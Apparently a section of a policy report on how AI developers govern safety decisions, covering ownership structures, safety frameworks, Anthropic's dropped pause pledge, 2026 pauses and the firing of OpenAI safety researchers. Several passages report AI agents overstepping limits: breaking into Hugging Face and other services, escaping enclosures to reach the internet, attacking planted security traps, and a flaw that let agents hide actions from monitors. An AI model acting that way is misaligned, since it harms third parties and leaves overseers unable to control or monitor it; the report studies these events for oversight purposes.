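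### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three other large American developers have no equivalent of the trust. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the shareholder votes, and The Legal 500 reports that a new lawsuit in Delaware challenges a change to Meta's shares meant to preserve his control. SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands when it went public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

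These companies publish little about who makes the final decision on a release, so the last column of the table is based on the authority that managers and boards ordinarily have.

| Developer | Who controls the votes | Board committee for AI safety | Who can halt a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through Alphabet | No dedicated committee known; Alphabet's audit committee oversees risk in general | Google's and Google DeepMind's managers, or Alphabet's board |
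| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No dedicated committee known | Zuckerberg as chief executive, or a board that he can replace |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | No dedicated committee known | Musk as SpaceX's chief executive, or its board |

Zuckerberg or Musk could cancel a launch in an afternoon, much faster than Anthropic's trustees could, but nobody could easily force either of them to do it. Anthropic's structure is stronger in this respect because its trustees, who don't work for the company or own any of it, can replace most of its board.

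### Does freedom from investors make a company safer?

Anthropic defends its structure as a way to keep market pressure from overriding its mission. In the filing, it describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that it may make decisions that hurt the share price. Few investors could force it to act differently, since they can't win a vote.

This addresses a problem that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Suppose a careful company's shares are worth $80 and a bidder who would scrap its safety work offers $100. A shareholder with 50 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She may want the company to stay careful, but her 50 shares among millions won't decide the outcome, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder takes over the company even though most of them would have preferred that it stay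 as it was.

In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Musk's price for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse. At Anthropic, the founders' votes and the trust's board seats add protection, so a hostile bidder could buy every Class A share and still not control the company.

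In reply to a critic, Dario Amodei listed costly choices Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological information very strictly and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) and agrees that the choices were costly, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. The critic's own list included Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause unilaterally. Amodei's examples are good evidence that managers who are free of investors sometimes choose caution, but they don't show that anyone else had the power to require it, which a check needs.

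Investors are not the only source of commercial pressure. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, which over a full year would come to slightly less than the amount due. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares, so it could afford to delay a model by three months. A pause of several years would be much harder, no matter who controlled the votes.

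*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies Hart and Zingales's idea to AI developers and argues that the special structures at OpenAI and Anthropic probably cannot resist the profit motive. OpenAI's experience supports this. In 2023 its board gave way to pressure from staff and Microsoft, without a takeover bid or a shareholder vote. Anthropic also depends on its staff and its suppliers of computing power.

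Some scholars worry that the guardians of a company's mission will do too much. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) compare the AI companies to Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors protect the ice-cream maker's social mission, and those directors chose their own successors. In 2021 they announced that the company would stop licensing its ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell it there. In a summary carried by EIN Presswire, Fried and Reiter argue that the directors had harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They think the fear of such a failure can explain why Anthropic gave a supermajority of investors the power to remove its guardians.

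Investors' losses are a poor measure of an AI safety check, because a worthwhile delay may cost them a great deal. A more troubling possibility is that intervening could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. If Anthropic's trustees had the directors they chose force out Dario Amodei, and he took the best researchers to a less careful rival, the world could be worse off than if the trustees had done nothing. Trustees who foresee this may hesitate to act even when they are right about the model's risks.

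### The case for public control

Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard scholar who judged that OpenAI's crisis had exposed the limits of corporate governance, does not think better design will solve the problem. He thinks a company that is serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. Anthropic has thoroughly limited the power of its investors, but its founder share increases the power of its executives, since the chief executive and the president are two of the seven people who control that share.

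According to Board Agenda's summary, Tallarita advises companies to try to make safety profitable. Their boards also need "cognitive distance", meaning that some directors should see the risks differently from the people who build AI. Anthropic's board may do quite well on this point, because a drug company executive and a former White House official watch over safety. But directors who know less about AI depend more on the company's own researchers to explain what has gone wrong.

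But Tallarita regards all this as useful mainly during a transition. No corporate planner, he writes, has yet found a fully reliable way to prevent amoral drift, and if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a cautious board to "pull the plug". An ordinary company can learn from a bad product and replace the directors who approved it, but doing so after a catastrophe would be too late, so he concludes that governments must control the risk beforehand. In November, after Anthropic filed its S-1, he and Frazier (2026) discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit, in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*.

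Competition strengthens his argument. Even a perfect trust could stop only Anthropic, and a rival might then release a similar model. Anthropic seems to accept this. Mowshowitz finds in the S-1 that the company will admit outside evaluators whether or not other labs do, but will not slow development unless the whole industry does. A public authority can impose the same delay on every developer in its territory, so no company has to fear losing the market to a less cautious rival there.

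Governments can also press companies to loosen their safeguards. In February 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to end a $200 million contract unless Anthropic removed restrictions on the military use of its models. Protecting a board from shareholders does not protect it from this kind of pressure. Britain's limits on industrial risk avoid some of this danger because regulators published them in advance and applied them to every operator, whereas Hegseth made his demand of one company that wanted to keep his department's business.

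## Do AI companies keep their own safety limits when it costs them?

British regulators publish limits on industrial risk before any operator asks to exceed them. AI developers have written similar rules for themselves, called safety frameworks. A framework lists the dangerous capabilities a model might acquire and the safeguards the developer must have in place if it does. If the developer intends to follow it, the framework gives the directors of OpenAI and the trustees of Anthropic a rule fixed in advance, which they otherwise lack. But the company that has to obey the rule also writes and interprets it, and can change it.

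### How a safety framework works

A framework consists mostly of if-then promises. One of Anthropic's promises covers chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Staff test for this by questioning the model on biology and by running slower laboratory trials that measure how much it helps people do the work. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic has to apply safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

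Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the company's risk report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much the same danger. The trustees then have a kind of veto. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes deciding whether the case depends heavily enough on that argument to require the trustees' approval.

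Anthropic's promise about weapons has worked fairly well. In May 2025 the company could not tell whether its newest model had crossed the threshold, and it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build more accurate classifiers, and says the cost of the safeguards was reasonable. This is good evidence that a written limit can change what a company does, but not that a company will keep one when the cost is high.

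### Scores out of 100

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks on how each company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is in charge. They published a quotation and their reasoning for every judgement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The science is young, as developers often point out, but that only partly explains such gaps. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The difference was largest on governance, where copying would have earned 75% and the median company scored 20%. Appointing a senior risk officer or giving internal auditors a role requires no new science, yet more than half the companies scored zero on each. Under most frameworks, the company "may consider"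 drastic steps such as a pause, and many frameworks left it unclear who would make the final decision.

Stelling and colleagues also found that the companies had hardly developed their safeguards against losing control of a model, and mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven months later, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents. The researchers scored only whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced two months after the study came out.

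### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic said in its original policy, from September 2023, that its safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company loosened the policy in smaller ways before dropping the promise to pause. In October 2024, it stopped naming its tests in advance and allowed six months of improvements to a model, up from three, before a full round of testing. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stricter safeguards, it decided that those safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

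Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each change. Testing every three months had left its staff little time to improve the tests, and only a few employees could have stolen a model. Each change also made the policy easier to comply with.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. But Anthropic did turn some safeguards it had planned for more dangerous models, such as a demanding standard of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry.

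Anthropic's explanation is that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. It also says that a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and that developers have more powerful models by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but the uncertain results made a weak case for that, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

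The company also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements alone. It cited a report from the research institute RAND that called the strongest security standard "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

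Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some decided no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. An Anthropic employee defended the policy change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

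In the comments on another copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader replied that Anthropic's own staff had described the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions, often while defending the company against the charge that it had broken a vaguer promise not to speed up AI. The defence that the policy's text allowed an exception is correct, but it doesn't answer this complaint, because people who trusted Anthropic based on what its staff told them had little reason to look for one.

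Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by defining its future safeguards so weakly that it could always meet them. It says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Changing the rule openly was more honest, but Anthropic removed it before it had ever forced the company to stop, so nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge once that meant losing the lead to a rival. Changes to the policy require the board's approval after it consults the trust, so Anthropic could change the pledge whenever the board agreed.

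### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a risk report every three to six months. The goals are not binding, but it has met at least one of them early. That goal was to have an automated method of finding gaps in its weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that, by its own comparison, the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target.

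The company also retained two promises to delay, both of which depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

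Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival has poor safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not all of its competitors are careful. A close race with at least one careless company is probably the most likely situation, and the model of competing teams predicts that developers will cut safety most in such a race. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases its promises don't cover.

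Both promises also take effect only when a model is very advanced. To count as highly capable, it must be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or AI progress must roughly double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In July 2026 Anthropic said the second condition is not met if AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose models had been improving by 10 points a year on some scale and would now improve by only 4 without AI's help, but AI keeps the pace at 10. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI, but Anthropic would not consider the condition met, because the overall pace has not changed.

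Anthropic says the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, so a steady pace of progress doesn't count. That definition is reasonable, but Anthropic's promises to delay and the requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted risk report both take effect at the same threshold. Making it harder to cross therefore also postpones those duties.

Some revisions weakened the policy, but in April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

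In the April 2025 edition of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to publicly announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. If every developer adopts such a clause, one careless release could give them all a reason to loosen their rules.

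### OpenAI's most dangerous model

OpenAI had to make several expensive decisions in 2026, most of them because its agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test in July. The agents also broke into four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. They started without direct access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) said that an unreleased model involved was a research prototype that it never meant to sell and has since deactivated. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

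The company first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It soon resumed some of this work under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

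During this time, OpenAI tested Astra, its next major model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Lower levels mainly require safeguards before release, but a Critical model also needs them during development because it could do serious damage before any customer uses it.

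The April 2025 edition of the framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It is hard to say whether OpenAI complied. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that some of Astra's training and testing already met its new security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. So the company was writing the standard while it decided which work could continue. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

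Some of the new requirements are strict. If OpenAI's monitoring detects a probable breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before this rule, staff let a suspicious hacking test continue. The rule makes such a decision much harder to justify, because staff now have to show that it is safe to go on. The monitoring is also expensive, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

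By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. In one test the model built a complete attack on a well-protected browser and gained control of the computer running it. OpenAI still decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. In a set of attempts to trick it into helping hackers, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring for the other 8.5%.

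OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible tasks, and planted tempting security systems that they could attack instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into them in 56% of the tests that simulated the original hacking exercise, while Astra never did. Such a large difference suggests that training had improved, unless Astra recognised the trap.

The Critical rating changed what OpenAI sold. At first, only a small group of testers got the model's full hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted several weeks of delay, higher running costs and a more irritating product to make the model safer. Its limit partly held, but the company kept the power to decide when it had done enough.

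### Pauses after something went wrong

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training, testing and internal use of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and the agents escaped from their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The August overhaul had therefore left serious weaknesses in the controls that OpenAI had thought strong enough for its largest training run on 28 August.

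OpenAI found those holes by looking for them while its most valuable work was paused. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", though OpenAI gave no figure. The company also complained that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a product planned for October, because of a test result rather than damage to a third party. The summer's attacks must have made the decision easier, since OpenAI already had to answer to investigators and a model with the same fault would have been hard to defend.

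After its models broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations in the summer and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Stopping the tests removed the immediate danger, but Anthropic learned less about its models' hacking abilities until testing resumed.

The table lists these decisions alongside the dropped pledge and a delay that Anthropic announced in November. Neither company has fully explained who made each decision, so the fourth column is based partly on who normally has the authority to make such decisions.

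| Decision (2026) | What prompted it | Before or after harm | Who decided | What it cost | Could outsiders confirm it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Competition, unclear tests, lack of regulation | Before any pause under the pledge | The board, after consulting the trust | Trust among some supporters | Yes, from the published policy |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and its largest run for longer (summer) | Hugging Face attack; early tests of Astra | After | OpenAI's managers | Delayed research; about 20% more computing for monitored work | No; outsiders investigated the attack, not the pause |
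| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and some training (summer) | Break-ins by its own models | After | Anthropic's managers | Several weeks of testing and training | No |
| OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" and restricts its release (September) | Its own tests | Before any known harm by Astra | OpenAI's managers; the Safety and Security Committee could have blocked release | Weeks of delay, fewer features, interrupted customers | Partly; users can see the restrictions |
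| OpenAI pauses its most capable models for 11 days (September) | A model's unauthorised internet access | After the escape, which OpenAI says it contained | OpenAI's managers | Not disclosed | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Its own tests | Before release | Unclear | A planned October product | Partly; the missing release was visible, the full results were not |
| Anthropic delays its next model and general releases (November) | Safety work behind schedule | Before | Announced by Dario Amodei | At least six weeks, plus lost sales | Partly; outsiders can see what it sells, but not what it trains |

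Companies made real sacrifices when they chose restraint, so those decisions were more than publicity. But the two fixed-length pauses lasted only two weeks and 11 days respectively, and the people who ordered them also decided when to end them. No developer has yet announced that it will stop until a safety problem is solved, whatever its competitors do.

### What has resumed since October

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, but did not tell the public until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed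 every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

Anthropic, by contrast, chose to delay its models. On 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company's market value had already fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion, so it was a difficult time to tell investors about a delay.

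Amodei said the delay came from Anthropic's decision that the next generation needed a higher standard of safety than the company could yet meet, not from any incident. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for only some of the lost time.

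Anthropic held back training because its safeguards were not ready, which is in effect what its old pledge had required before the company dropped it nine months earlier. The company can evidently be careful without a binding promise. But the delay also fits Mowshowitz's judgement in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. If the company had begun training in November as planned, nobody could have pointed to a rule it had broken, because neither of its remaining promises to delay applied.

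In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and limits on speed, because voluntary measures won't bind everyone. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Anthropic promised something close to this in 2023, but OpenAI's proposal would hold competitors to the same condition.

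Anthropic also plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI research by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company is due to start training its next model that month. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security. Under Anthropic's current policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision.

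## Can safety staff and internal auditors stop a release or raise an alarm?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer appears to have more formal power over a release than any safety employee at OpenAI. The officer shares the final decision on thresholds and safeguards with the chief executive. If both must agree, the officer has a veto, but using it would mean defying the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's seven founders, took the post in October 2024. A founder can resist a chief executive more easily than a hired manager could, but also gains a great deal from a successful release.

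OpenAI gives the equivalent job to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own staff that can only advise. The *Preparedness Framework* describes the members as leaders from across the company. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, they read one report on what a new model can do and another on its safeguards, then judge the remaining risk and advise whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject that advice. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision and can hold back a model. To stop a release it thinks is too dangerous, the group has to persuade either the managers who want to launch the model or the part-time committee above them.

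Outsiders know little about the group. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of the framework did not name the group's members, though *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that Sandhini Agarwal led it, according to a spokesperson. It would help to know how often managers have rejected the group's advice. Managers might also bypass such a group, as Mira Murati's testimony about Altman suggests.

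One argument for limiting safety staff to an advisory role is that if they could veto a launch, managers would have a stronger reason to appoint people who rarely object. OpenAI could still require its leaders to explain in writing to the SSC each time they reject the group's advice.

### Computing power and human attention

Safety researchers need many of the same chips that their colleagues use to build the next model. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company calls this estimate conservative and says computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A single week is also a small sample. Anthropic says in *Measurements for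 understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators will monitor figures of this kind, which would make them more useful.

Human attention may be more limited than computing power. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent takes it, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, but people see only about 50 of them. That may be a sensible division of labour, but it means safety staff will probably miss a danger unless the software ranks it near the top.

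OpenAI's history is a reason to be wary of promises about resources. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI closed the team the same week. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* cites a Fortune report that the team never got its 20%.

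The two percentages aren't comparable, because OpenAI promised a share of a fixed stock of computing over four years, whereas Anthropic measured a share of one week's research. But Anthropic at least reported something that had happened. OpenAI published no running total, so its managers could repeatedly favour product launches without announcing a change of plan.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

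Safety staff who can't block a release can still argue against it, inside the company or with experts elsewhere. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had done a lot of this. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni was trying to persuade AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

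The dispute grew out of Balesni's subject. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's staff used it to investigate what the agents had done at Hugging Face. Some newer designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which may make the model more capable but harder to monitor.

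On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique of this kind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", but the company began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR examine the agents' logs. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source. A week later OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

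Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that OpenAI said the researchers had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. OpenAI told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not its only reason for firing them.

The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to The Information and say the article damaged their work. Korbak says OpenAI was still writing its rules for the METR investigation while he worked on it, and that he tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from his material before sharing it, checked with his managers and discussed the work with board members.

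Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

Korbak says OpenAI explained his firing only orally. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers objected to how he had communicated with METR but wouldn't say what he had done wrong. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni thinks the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over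 AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

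OpenAI objected less to the letter's recommendations. The researchers wanted it to avoid making its models harder to monitor, set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups, and keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company. A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with these proposals, according to a memo quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and the rules on outside contacts will be an early test of whether it did.

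Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. A company is entitled to protect its designs. Even Anthropic, which has promised METR's staff access much like an employee's, excludes model architectures from what its staff should share with them. OpenAI may also have legal reasons to keep its evidence private. The SSC could presumably examine that evidence, and would be the natural body to judge whether the three broke a clear rule or one that nobody had written down. But the public answer to their letter came from managers whom the SSC is supposed to oversee.

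The dismissals may discourage other employees whichever account is correct. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He is not a neutral witness, but employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. OpenAI had earlier fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024, over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

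### Warnings before the attack

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, and wanted answers by 13 November. They also asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

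The lawmakers' letter also repeats an allegation, first reported by The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

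On the day the lawmakers wrote, OpenAI said it had tested its new monitors on a replay of the incident and that they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The people who built the monitors knew what had happened, so the test probably overstates how well they work. Still, it suggests that better monitoring, which the two employees had wanted, might have given OpenAI time to prevent the attack. If the account is accurate, the warning reached people with the power to act and they put the schedule first, much as managers did when they overruled their engineers before the Challenger launch. Nobody has said publicly whether the SSC heard about the warning.

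David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this approach builds in periodic failures, which will do more damage as models improve.

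Robinson, a former OpenAI safety employee, wrote that AI developers build in far fewer backups than nuclear engineers and aircraft designers, although losing control of AI could do more harm than a meltdown. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he considered staying to change OpenAI from inside but thought this was nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast. He wants developers to bring in safety experts from other fields. Before anyone builds much more capable systems, he also wants new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

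OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports this. Its two fixed-length pauses fit Robinson's description better, because both followed an escape. Robinson's claim about culture is hard to prove, but he knew OpenAI's written rules as well as almost anyone and did not think more rules would be enough.

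### What protects staff who report a danger

OpenAI and Anthropic both let staff report concerns anonymously. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let employees report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about the officer. How well these channels work depends on the managers who run them, so employees may also need legal protection.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover people who report lawbreaking. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees pointed out in an open letter that this leaves a gap, because many of the dangers that worried them were legal. California partly closed the gap with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even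 if the company has broken no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response, and pass reports to their officers and directors every quarter. In court, an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

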